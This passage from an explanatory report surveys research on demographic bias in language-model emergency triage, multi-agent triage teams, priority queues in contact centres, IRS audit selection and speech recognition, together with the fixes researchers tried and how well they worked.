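The last two columns of the table split the flips by which patient got the less urgent level. DeepSeek's answers flipped in 12.0% of pairs. The woman got the less urgent level in 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%, a net disadvantage to women of 4.4 percentage points. Nemotron's answers flipped more than three times as often, but slightly more of those flips went against men. A hospital that chose between these two models by flip rate would pick DeepSeek, despite its net disadvantage to women.

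The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where a delay can be most dangerous. Among DeepSeek's chest-pain flips, 91 went against the woman and 10 against the man. Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one.

Gemini's bias against women also grew with age. The ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those over 65. Among people hospitalized with heart attacks, however, women's death rates compare worst with men's at younger ages. A hospital that checked only for disparities already known from human care could therefore miss this one.

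DeepSeek would have passed a calibration test for sex. Young and Matthews found that, within each triage level it assigned, the shares of men and women who had been admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Researchers in Bordeaux used a language model to study nurses' triage decisions rather than the model's own. *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which is to train a model to copy nurses' recorded decisions and then change the patient's sex. If the model has learned the nurses' habits, its responses may reveal them. The larger follow-up, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), tested the model on 72,444 visits to Bordeaux University Hospital that it hadn't seen in training. A second model rewrote the notes to change the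 patient's sex. Two reviewers checked 500 of the French rewrites and found none that had altered the clinical facts.

In the Bordeaux records, the female version of a patient was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level. In the Boston records, the difference was 2.2 points. The two versions got different levels much more often than that, in 8.4% of Bordeaux cases and 28.2% of Boston cases, but most of those differences cancelled out because they went in both directions.

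The effect in Bordeaux was larger when the triage nurse was a woman and close to zero when the nurse was a man. This is some evidence that the model learned a pattern in the nurses' decisions, because an error in the model itself would be unlikely to depend on who the nurse was. Guerra-Adames and colleagues calculate that a difference of 1.1 points across France would mean about 110,000 extra less-urgent ratings for women each year. They say this figure should carry little practical weight, since nobody has checked it against what nurses do at the bedside.

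### When the Black version is more urgent

In tests of race, by contrast, the minority group often gets the more urgent rating. The best-known test first appeared in an early version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024). The full study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with different personal details, which produced more than 1.7 million answers about triage, further tests, treatment and mental-health assessment. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the researchers compared these answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's answers to a version without personal details.

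According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often than the comparison group. They recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. This extra attention is not always better treatment, since a gay man with a broken wrist gains nothing from a psychiatric assessment. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes, so a poor patient may miss a scan that a rich one would get.

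Newer models haven't necessarily improved. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with the same 32 labels. Its decisions varied with the labels at least as much as the older GPT-4o's, and more on several measures.

Wang and colleagues found a racial difference in the same direction in five open models. In 1,440 comparisons per model, each model rated the Black version of a patient as more urgent between 63 and 127 times, and the White version between 11 and 26 times. Random variation can't easily explain a gap this large.

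Sax and colleagues found the opposite among Californian nurses, who undertriaged Black patients more often than White patients. The models in these tests had not been trained on one hospital's triage decisions, so there was no particular reason to expect them to match the nurses. The models may have learned to associate the word "Black" with higher medical risk, or their training against prejudice may have overcorrected, but none of these studies tests either explanation.

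*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined sex and race together. Language models performed better than conventional machine-learning models when data were missing or patients were unfamiliar, but they still favored some groups over others in particular clinical situations. A more accurate model can therefore still need a separate check for bias.

### One extra line in a child's record

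Aljohani and colleagues tested a wider range of details in cases involving children. They added one line to each case, such as "Requires interpreter at triage" or a statement that the family had no insurance, and compared the ratings with and without it. They instructed every model to ignore such information.

The models often rated identical patients differently. MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model, changed 41.2% of its ratings, and about three-quarters of those changes lowered the urgency. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B changed almost as many (40.8%), but its changes were evenly split between raising and lowering the urgency. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably made a model's ratings more stable.

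These rates need careful reading, because adding any line can affect a model. A small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating for 19.0% of the children when the added line said only that the family spoke English. A more useful comparison is between two added lines:

| Line added for Qwen2.5-7B | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |

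The model rated children whose families needed an interpreter as more urgent than children from English-speaking families. That might be sensible caution, since staff may learn less from a family they can't talk to easily, but it goes against the instructions and could make other children wait longer.

Some of the added details, such as an ambulance crew calling ahead, can matter medically, so the researchers left them out of their main measure of bias.

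### Labels that make patients look less deserving

Details other than race and sex can also affect a decision. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested 18 kinds of added detail, as Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. They used records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked several models which patient to see first, then added a detail to the record of the one who would get worse. They ran 221,556 comparisons in total.

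When choosing between two patients using only neutral clinical information, the models picked the right one at a rate well above chance. Describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful changes in every model, with records from both hospitals, and switched the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

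A history of frequent visits might help a doctor judge risk, but the researchers also compared stigmatising descriptions with neutral ones, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions". The stigmatising wording had a larger harmful effect in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Tone may not explain the whole difference, since the neutral phrase also mentions chronic illnesses.

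In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that one stigmatising sentence in a clinical note was enough to move models towards less aggressive care, and that more of this language had a larger effect. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* tested 32 proxy features, in both positive and negative wording. These features changed models' triage decisions on MIMIC-IV-ED cases even when the record didn't state the patient's race or sex.

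### What a flip means for a real patient

In most of these studies, a flip shows that a model was inconsistent but not which version of the patient got the wrong level, because the vignette has no true answer. Researchers often use the nurse's original level as a reference, but nurses make mistakes too, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that triage has no agreed gold standard. It helps to know what later happened to the patient, as in Jarrett's study, though a nurse has to decide without that information.

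The harm from a difference also depends on whether the model tends to rate patients too low or too high. Wang and colleagues had nurses' triage levels for 60 of their cases, and compared with those, their models tended to rate patients too low. Llama, for example, gave 53% of cases too little urgency and 12% too much. When such a model rates the Black version of a case as more urgent, its rating is often closer to the nurse's, so the White patient may be the one at risk. If the model rated most patients too high, the same difference would mainly waste beds and staff time.

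Many triage systems accept some overtriage to avoid missing a dangerous illness, so moving a patient up a level is usually less harmful than moving one down. But if a model moves patients up because of their race, equally sick patients of other races wait longer.

The results for race, sex and stigma may conflict less than they seem to. Jarrett and colleagues asked a model to choose between two patients, while most of the other studies asked for a level on a five-point scale, and each used a different set of models. Real patients also differ by more than a single word. A Black woman's record might mention her race, sex, insurance and six visits in the past year, and some of those details could raise the urgency a model assigns her while others lower it. If staff write about one group in more stigmatising language, that group could end up lower in the queue even when mentioning its race leads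 a model to assign higher urgency. These experiments can't measure the combined effect because most of them change one detail at a time.

These results also can't show how many patients are affected. Young and Matthews chose cases from all five triage levels, so 16.8% of their cases were level 1, compared with 5.9% of real visits in their data. Their vignettes also left out how patients looked, breathed and walked. A nurse would see all of that and could overrule the model.

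### Teams of models agree on the same bias

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case, expecting the group to correct individual mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether this also removes bias. Five copies of a model rated each of 120 MIMIC-IV emergency cases separately, then read other copies' answers and reconsidered their own over two rounds. The model combined the five final answers into one decision.

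The researchers tried five families of models and four ways for the copies to communicate:

- Every copy read all the others.
- The copies formed a ring, and each read its two neighbours.
- They formed a chain, and each read only the one before it.
- One copy read all the others, which read only that one.

In all 20 combinations, the team gave Black versions more urgent triage than White versions on average. The researchers ran each combination three times. The gap favoured Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs and was exactly zero in the other three. The team also triaged Hispanic versions more urgently than White ones in 19 combinations, and Asian versions in 18.

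The average gaps were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of an ESI level. A gap of 0.05 would result from moving five more Black patients than White patients up one level for every 100 of each. The 20 combinations used the same 120 cases, so they aren't 20 independent confirmations. Wang and colleagues also report that every model has at least one team structure that makes its bias larger. That finding is less certain, because many of the differences between structures are no bigger than the differences between repeated runs.

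The case of the man with the fever shows how discussion can hide a bias. At first, only two of the five copies treated his Black and White versions alike, giving both level 3. After reading the other copies' answers, both switched to level 2 for the Black version. The team's final answer was unanimous, with level 2 for the Black version and level 3 for the White version.

Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because an unequal decision looks like a neutral consensus. Anyone reviewing only one version would see five matching answers and a defensible triage level. Reading the models' reasons doesn't reveal the disparity either. When the researchers asked two of the models to give reasons, the AI team's decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

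An accuracy check would also miss the bias, because the average error against the nurses' levels differed by no more than 0.044 of a level between Black and White versions in any combination. To detect it, someone has to run the whole team on both versions and compare the decisions. Testing the model alone isn't enough, since the size of the gap can change once copies communicate.

### Fixes the researchers tried

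Hiding a patient's name, age and sex cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%. Its agreement with nurses barely changed, falling from 0.598 to 0.584 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement fell more for the other models. Nemotron's fell from 0.436 to 0.208, perhaps partly because age is useful for judging how ill someone is.

Young and Matthews also hid the name and sex but kept the age. DeepSeek still showed an imbalance of 1.25 against women, which they attribute to age. However, this test compared each altered record with the original, while the test that hid all three details compared two altered records with each other, so the two results can't show how much age contributes.

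Guerra-Adames and colleagues also retrained their model on Boston records without the sex field or gendered language, and the average gap between men and women fell from 0.033 of a triage level to 0.0005. The model's agreement with nurses rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627. They haven't repeated this with the French records.

Young and Matthews had mixed results when they instructed their models to use only clinical severity and not let demographics influence them. Gemini flipped as often as before, though its imbalance against women shrank from 1.34 to 1.10. Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%.

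Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all five models' agreement with nurses and raised the flip rates of four. DeepSeek's flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, and Mistral's and GPT-4.1-Nano's both reached 46.9%. Gemini's stayed about the same only because it put 93% of patients at level 1. Its agreement with nurses fell from 0.598 to 0.006, which makes it useless for triage. Young and Matthews suggest that models treat each risk they list as another reason for urgency. Longer answers may also vary more from run to run, so repeated runs using these instructions are needed to tell how much of the increase in flips is related to sex.

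Extra training did better in the study of children's cases. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on triage examples that nurses had rated, and the share of its ratings that changed after a line was added to the case fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. A model could score well on this test by ignoring every addition, so the researchers also added medical emergencies. When the added line said the child was now having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency in every case, while the original model did so in 85.8%. The trained model therefore still responded to relevant information, but training on nurses' decisions could also have taught it the nurses' biases.

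In Wang's teams, either adding a fairness instruction or removing the patient's race at the final step changed the racial gap by no more than about 0.02 of a triage level, because the five copies had already factored race into the levels they chose. Warning every copy about stereotypes and asking it to set them aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Pooling several versions of the patient worked better. The researchers gave each of the five copies a different version: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or no stated race. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94% by the end of the discussion. The gap didn't shrink reliably in the chain, where the copies never saw all five answers, and it grew in three of the five models.

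Those percentages describe disagreement within the team. The final decision can't differ by race under this method, because the team makes one decision from all the versions. Two simpler methods also guarantee this. One leaves race out from the start, and the other runs the team on each version and averages the decisions. Both were about as accurate as the original teams. They are easier to use when race appears as a single word, but they wouldn't stop a model from reacting to a phrase such as "heavy user of the emergency department" elsewhere in the record.

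## Who waits longer when customers and taxpayers are ranked by predicted value?

When a company answers its most valuable callers first, a group that spends less on average will wait longer, even if the company doesn't know who belongs to it. On a busy line the difference can be large. We don't know how often this happens, because there appears to be no public study of waiting times by race in a commercial routing system in real use. The best evidence outside health comes from US tax audits. Researchers estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record race. As with the hospital algorithm in the 2019 study, much of the gap depends on what the system tries to predict.

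### How a call reaches an agent

Many contact centres first route calls by skill. Someone who chooses "billing" or asks for Spanish joins the queue for agents who handle billing or speak Spanish. This doesn't require ranking callers, but those who ask for Spanish can still wait longer if the company employs too few Spanish-speaking agents.

Predictive routing tries to find the best pairing of caller and agent. The company trains a model on past calls, using what it knew about each caller, which agent answered and how the call ended, for example in a sale or a cancelled contract. When a new call comes in, the model estimates how it would go with each agent, and the software chooses a pairing. This mostly affects which agent answers. The strongest agents can't take every call, so if the model predicts little value from callers in poorer districts, the software may leave them with weaker agents.

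A company can also rank callers by customer lifetime value, which is the profit it expects from a customer over the rest of the relationship. A simple version is

V = m × r / (1 + d − r)

Here m is the yearly profit from the customer, r is the chance that the customer stays another year, and d is a discount rate that makes later profits count for less. With a 90% chance of staying and a 10% discount rate, a customer who brings in $200 a year is worth $900 and one who brings in $100 is worth $450. The company can then put high-value callers at the front of the queue.

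Customers rarely see these scores. In 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies were using them to decide, among other things, how long callers waited on hold. The report is reasonable evidence that the practice existed, but it is old and doesn't show how waits differed between racial groups.

### When spending stands in for need

Past spending depends on income and on what people are able to buy. A family with one cheap prepaid phone will have a lower lifetime value than a family with four contracts and home broadband. If the same fault cuts off both families, the first may need help more urgently because it has no other way to get online. A customer can also have a low score because the company never offered its best service in that neighbourhood.

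If the company means to rank callers by urgency, using lifetime value is another case of label bias, because it measures spending instead of need. But a company may openly want to favour its most profitable customers. Lifetime value then measures what the company wants, and the question is whether profit justifies the gap in waiting times. Profit is a better reason on a sales line than on a line for reporting stolen bank cards.

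Long waits could also lower customers' scores. If poor service cuts the chance of staying from 90% to 80%, the $900 customer is worth $533. A company that updates its scores would then move similar customers further back in the queue, and more of them might leave. This loop is plausible, though nobody seems to have documented it in a contact centre.

### One agent and two ranks of caller

A small queue shows how much priority can matter. Suppose one agent takes calls that last five minutes on average. Calls arrive at random at a rate of 10.8 an hour, and the agent could handle 12, so the agent is busy 90% of the time. Call lengths also vary at random, following the exponential pattern that textbook queue models use. If the agent answers callers in order, the average wait is

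load × call length / (1 − load) = 0.9 × 5 / 0.1 = 45 minutes

Now suppose the company ranks half of its callers high and answers them first, without interrupting a call that has already started. A new caller finds an average of 4.5 minutes left on the current call, counting zero when the agent is free. High-ranked callers wait for that call to finish and for any other high-ranked callers ahead of them, who make up a load of only 45%. Their average wait is

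4.5 / (1 − 0.45) = 8.2 minutes

Low-ranked callers wait for everybody already ahead of them, and also for high-ranked callers who ring later and go past them. Their average wait is

4.5 / [(1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.9)] = 81.8 minutes

Suppose that callers come equally from two groups, and that 60% of group A and 40% of group B rank high.

| | Average wait, first come, first served | Average wait with priority |
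|---|---|---|
| High-ranked callers | 45 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Low-ranked callers | 45 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Group A | 45 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Group B | 45 minutes | 52 minutes |

The average wait over all callers is still 45 minutes, because ranking people doesn't give the agent more time. Group A's shorter waits therefore make group B's waits longer. No individual caller could notice the gap, because two callers with the same rank wait equally long on average whatever their group, and many people in group B get through in eight minutes.

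These numbers are illustrative. A real contact centre has many agents, and people hang up long before 82 minutes, so some of the harm would appear as abandoned calls. The gap also shrinks quickly when the line is quieter. At 70% load, the two groups would wait about 10 and 13 minutes. Giving fewer callers priority narrows the gap too. If only 12% of group A and 8% of group B ranked high, the gap at 90% load would be under two minutes. To find out whether its ranking matters, a company would therefore have to look at its busiest hours and at how many callers it moves to the front.

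### Why using group information can backfire

The company in the queue example knows nothing about its callers' groups. Ukanwa and Rust (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination in Service*, modelled a company that does use this information, without any prejudice, to make up for what it doesn't know about individuals. Their example is a bank deciding whom to lend to. The bank can't observe in advance how profitable an applicant will be, so it combines the applicant's own score with the average for the applicant's group:

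expected value = γ × individual score + (1 − γ) × group average

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. It rises when scores are more accurate. It also rises when people within a group differ more from one another, because the group average then predicts each person less accurately.

In one of the paper's examples, γ is 0.5 and the group averages are 723 and 640. If one applicant from each group scores 550, their expected values are 636.5 and 595. A bank with a cutoff of 620 would accept the first and reject the second. To get a loan, an applicant from the group with the lower average would need a score of 600, compared with 517 for an applicant from the other group.

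Ukanwa and Rust prove that, for a bank with no competitors, this policy is more profitable on average than ignoring groups. They then simulated a city with 200 people and four banks, two of which used group information. People found out from one another who had got loans, and favoured banks that seemed likely to accept them. When the group averages stayed constant, the banks that used group information made more on each loan ($72.83 against $69.05), but the other two attracted more applicants and made about 6% more profit in total.

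Further simulations showed that this reversal requires both word of mouth and a competitor that ignores group membership. Those conditions are harder to meet on a telephone line than in lending, because people can find out which of their friends got a loan, whereas a caller who spends an hour on hold will probably assume it's a busy day. Ukanwa and Rust cite one earlier study in which giving some customers priority was profitable and another in which the customers who lost out spread complaints.

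Their model also can't explain what is wrong with the queue example, because it counts unequal treatment as discrimination only when two customers are equally profitable. If group B really does bring in less money, the model doesn't count its longer waits as discrimination, and dropping group information from the score won't shorten them. Any objection to those waits has to rest on need or on the law, because the model gives no reason to expect them to cost the company money.

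### Whose complaints airlines answered

The available data on customer service come from human rather than automated decisions. *Racial Bias in Customer Service* examined more than 57,000 complaints to major US airlines on Twitter. Staff replied to fewer than half, so they were in effect choosing whom to help. The researchers used facial recognition on profile pictures to identify customers' race, and text mining to account for the complaints' content. Black customers were less likely to get a reply than otherwise similar White customers.

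*Racial bias in customer service* (Rui, 2024), a summary by one of the researchers, reports reply rates of 49.5% for White customers, 50.07% for Asian customers and 44.78% for Black customers. The gap disappeared when no picture revealed the customer's race, so the wording of the complaints is unlikely to explain it.

Rui recommends hiding profile pictures from staff. This is an easy fix for bias triggered by pictures, but it wouldn't change a ranking based on spending. The study measured whether customers got a reply, not how long they waited. It matters for automated routing mainly because a model trained to copy these replies could also learn to pass over Black customers.

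### Who gets a tax audit

To study waiting times properly, researchers would need a company's call records, its customer scores and some way to estimate callers' race. No company appears to have given outsiders all of that. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave outside researchers similar data on tax audits, and some of its staff took part in the research.

Taxpayers selected by this system are audited, and they can also wait a long time for their money. Many of the audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and can give them a refund even if they owe no tax. About two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants begin before the refund is paid, and the IRS typically holds the money until the audit ends. Claimants who don't reply usually lose the credit.

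In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. Because the IRS doesn't record race, they estimated it from names and addresses, so they could give only a range for the gap. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, compared with an overall audit rate of about 0.5%. The researchers found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018.

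Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits EITC claimants heavily. But even among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap was especially wide for unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than 4 percentage points.

At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others, so underreporting doesn't fully explain the gap. Elzayn and colleagues found this using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, because ordinary audits cover only the returns that the IRS chose.

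### What the IRS was trying to predict

Most audits of EITC claimants came from an automated programme called the Dependent Database. According to government documents, its purpose is to find people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. The IRS could instead have looked for the largest total amounts of unpaid tax, from any cause. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate both approaches, keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at about 1.45%.

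| How the system selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap because the two targets find different mistakes. Someone who wrongly claims a child loses a large credit, and the random audits found such errors on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The rules may be part of the reason. They generally let a married step-parent claim a child but not an unmarried partner who helps support one, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

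The people who owe the most hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. A model that predicts only overclaimed credits ranks them too low, because the credit is a small part of what they owe.

Changing the label also mattered in the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, but there the original label was a faulty proxy. An overclaimed credit is a real error that the IRS has a duty to catch, so the dispute is over which errors deserve priority. The agency had reasons for its choice, since estimates suggest that about a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and Congress and government watchdogs had pressed it to act. Audits by post are also cheap. Auditing an EITC return costs the IRS about $370 if the return has substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't.

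Switching targets would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold if their number stayed the same, but Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people because it has limited staff who can examine business accounts. When the researchers held the share of business returns at its existing level, the total-tax target selected more Black claimants than it had without that constraint, but still fewer than the IRS did.

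The real selection system is confidential, so these simulations can only approximate it, but their credit model produced a gap close to the actual one, which makes the explanation persuasive.

### Missing fathers and unanswered letters

The target explains only part of the gap. A perfect forecast of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the real gap was nearly 2. Some of the rest probably comes from errors that affect Black taxpayers more. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim, so a father's valid claim can look suspicious.

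The agency's measure of success may add to the problem. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the IRS tries to limit the number of audits that end without a change to the tax bill. But it counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer fails to reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. Since the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it could choose people who don't answer letters over people who owe more tax. GAO also found that some of the database's risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001.

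IRS officials also blamed dishonest tax preparers who mislead Black customers. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (TACRE) could not verify this in its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). IRS data suggested that Black taxpayers made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers. That difference is much too small to explain a threefold gap in audit rates, even if every such preparer attracted extra scrutiny. Elzayn and colleagues also found no evidence that the use of preparers was a major cause.

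### What the agency changed

Werfel (2023), then IRS commissioner, told Congress that the agency's internal work had confirmed the main finding. He promised far fewer postal audits of credits such as the EITC and said the agency had already changed how its risk scores use information about where children live.

On the first promise, TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax inspector, counted 86,521 new EITC audits in the division that handles most of them, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The cut spares many Black taxpayers an audit, and it should narrow the racial gap in audit rates across all taxpayers because so much of that gap came from the EITC. But it doesn't by itself make selection among EITC claimants fairer. If the 2014 audit rates for both groups fell by 53%, they would be about 1.4% for Black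 claimants and 0.5% for others, so the rate for Black claimants would still be nearly three times as high.

Fairer selection depends on the IRS's new models. The agency introduced a new scoring model for returns it processed in 2024 and planned two pilots. One uses machine learning to look for people who don't qualify for credits, so it keeps much of the old target. The other, which started in August 2024, looks for false business expenses and follows the Stanford-led study's suggestion more closely. The IRS has also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, but TIGTA reports that fathers' details are still missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants than for White claimants.

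TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Preliminary results from the business-expense pilot were due in June 2025, but the IRS doesn't appear to have published results from either pilot. Later audit counts will be harder to interpret because the IRS has since lost many of its staff. CFO Brew reports that new audits of individual tax returns fell by 30% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, so a further drop in EITC audits could reflect a shortage of auditors rather than fairer selection.

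## Do chatbots and voice systems serve all speakers equally well?

Chatbots and voice systems work better for some speakers than for others, and the people they misunderstand can end up in the wrong queue or give up. In tests published in 2026, speech recognisers still made more mistakes with Black Americans' speech than with White Americans'. Amazon's shopping chatbot gave more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. Researchers call this unequal performance a quality-of-service harm, and it can happen even on a line that doesn't rank callers by their value to the company. Nobody knows how many people it keeps from reaching a human agent, because researchers have measured errors in words and answers rather than what happens to the customer.

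### From a garbled word to the wrong queue

A voice system usually handles a call in stages. A speech recogniser turns the caller's request into text. A program called an intent classifier then picks the closest match from a list of reasons for calling, such as "billing" or "cancel an order", and the call goes to the queue for that reason. A chatbot doesn't need speech recognition because customers type their requests, but it can still misread their grammar or spelling.

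Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B ring a company. The speech recogniser garbles the important words for 5% of group A and 15% of group B. The classifier then misidentifies the reason for the call in 4% of clear requests and 60% of garbled ones. A quarter of the people who reach the wrong queue hang up, and the rest wait again for a transfer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
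| Important words garbled | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong reason, words clear | 38 | 34 |
| Wrong reason, words garbled | 30 | 90 |
| Total sent to the wrong queue | 68 | 124 |
| Hang up | 17 | 31 |

The recogniser fails three times as often for group B, but group B's callers reach the wrong queue only 1.8 times as often, because the classifier also makes mistakes with clear requests. A classifier that got only 20% of garbled requests wrong would send 48 people from group A and 64 from group B to the wrong queue. The size of the gap in routing therefore can't be worked out from the gap in speech recognition alone.

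Some systems ask callers to confirm the reason and try again if it's wrong. If a caller's accent caused the error, the recogniser may well make the same mistake on the second attempt, and the caller can end up repeating the step several times. If the cause was temporary, such as noise from a passing lorry, it is reasonable to assume that the second attempt is only as likely to fail as the first. On that assumption, only about 15 of group B's 124 callers would fail twice.

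### Speech recognition since 2020

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If someone says "I want to cancel my order" and the recogniser writes "counsel" for "cancel", one word in six is wrong, an error rate of 17%. Adding a stray "the" to the sentence would give the same rate. Mistaking "cancel" for "counsel" could send the call to the wrong queue, while the extra "the" would probably do no harm.

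In the best-known comparison, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested commercial speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, according to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025). *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes such gaps mainly to training recordings, which come disproportionately from White speakers of standard American English. It also describes a study in which speech recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects, a problem that separate averages for race and sex could hide.

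Scott and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. Sixteen people from Washington State read lists of words, each inside the same short sentence. The average error rate was 15% for White speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama people and 23% for Chicano speakers. Differences in pronunciation probably explain the gap, since everyone read the same words, which rules out differences in vocabulary or grammar. For example, some speakers pronounce "pen" like "pin", and some pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently while others don't.

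Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could shift an average considerably. The gap between Black and White speakers varied by company, from 10 percentage points for Apple and Google to 2 for Amazon and none for IBM. The paper appeared in 2025, but the researchers tested the systems in 2022, so its figures don't describe the products these companies sell now.

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and much larger test, with nine open models and about 43,000 recordings. About 26,000 of the recordings were of Americans reading the same set of sentences, and on these all nine models made the most errors with Black speakers. The gap between Black and White speakers was statistically significant for eight of the nine models.

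Five of the models use a large language model to turn sound into text. Because language models learn mostly from standard written English, one might expect them to widen racial gaps, but they didn't do so consistently. The model with the lowest error rate for Black speakers was one of these five, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B:

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |
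| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% |

Black callers would probably be better off with Qwen than with Whisper because Qwen gets fewer of their words wrong, even though Whisper looks much fairer when judged by the ratio between the groups. A company that chose a recogniser only for its small gap between groups could give everyone worse service.

### Words that nobody said

The pattern was different for accents. On a second set of recordings, the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 19.0% for speakers with Indian accents, compared with 17.6% for the smallest model and 13.2% for the middle one. Half of the largest model's errors were extra words. In one recording, the speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper produced "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". In another, it kept repeating a phrase about "the 1st day".

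Such errors could be especially troublesome for routing because an intent classifier might reject obvious nonsense and ask the caller to repeat the request, but would probably accept a fluent sentence. But most of Whisper's extra words were repetitions or small grammatical additions, and only about 9% changed the meaning in this way. They were also much rarer in the models that use a large language model. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, error rates for the six accents ranged from 4.4% to 8.0%.

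That advantage partly disappeared in noise. With moderate background noise, Qwen's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones, from 4.6% to 3.9%. Pauses also increased some models' errors. When Ginjala and colleagues added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smallest Whisper model's error rate rose more than fourfold for African accents but hardly changed for Canadian ones. Very poor sound often narrowed the gaps, because the models then failed for everyone.

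These were recordings of people reading aloud. A customer describing a billing problem over a bad line will hesitate and start again, so error rates on real calls could be much higher. People also switch between ways of speaking. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) points out that African American English varies by region and generation and keeps changing, so a speech recogniser that works for some of its speakers may fail others.

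Neither test measured recognition for people with a speech impairment, such as a stammer or slurred speech after a stroke. The errors after added silence give some reason to worry about callers who stammer, since a stammer can involve long pauses. But silence added to a fluent recording is a poor imitation of a stammer, and a company would need recordings of people who stammer to find out how well its voice menu works for them.

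### A jacket and a missing "is"

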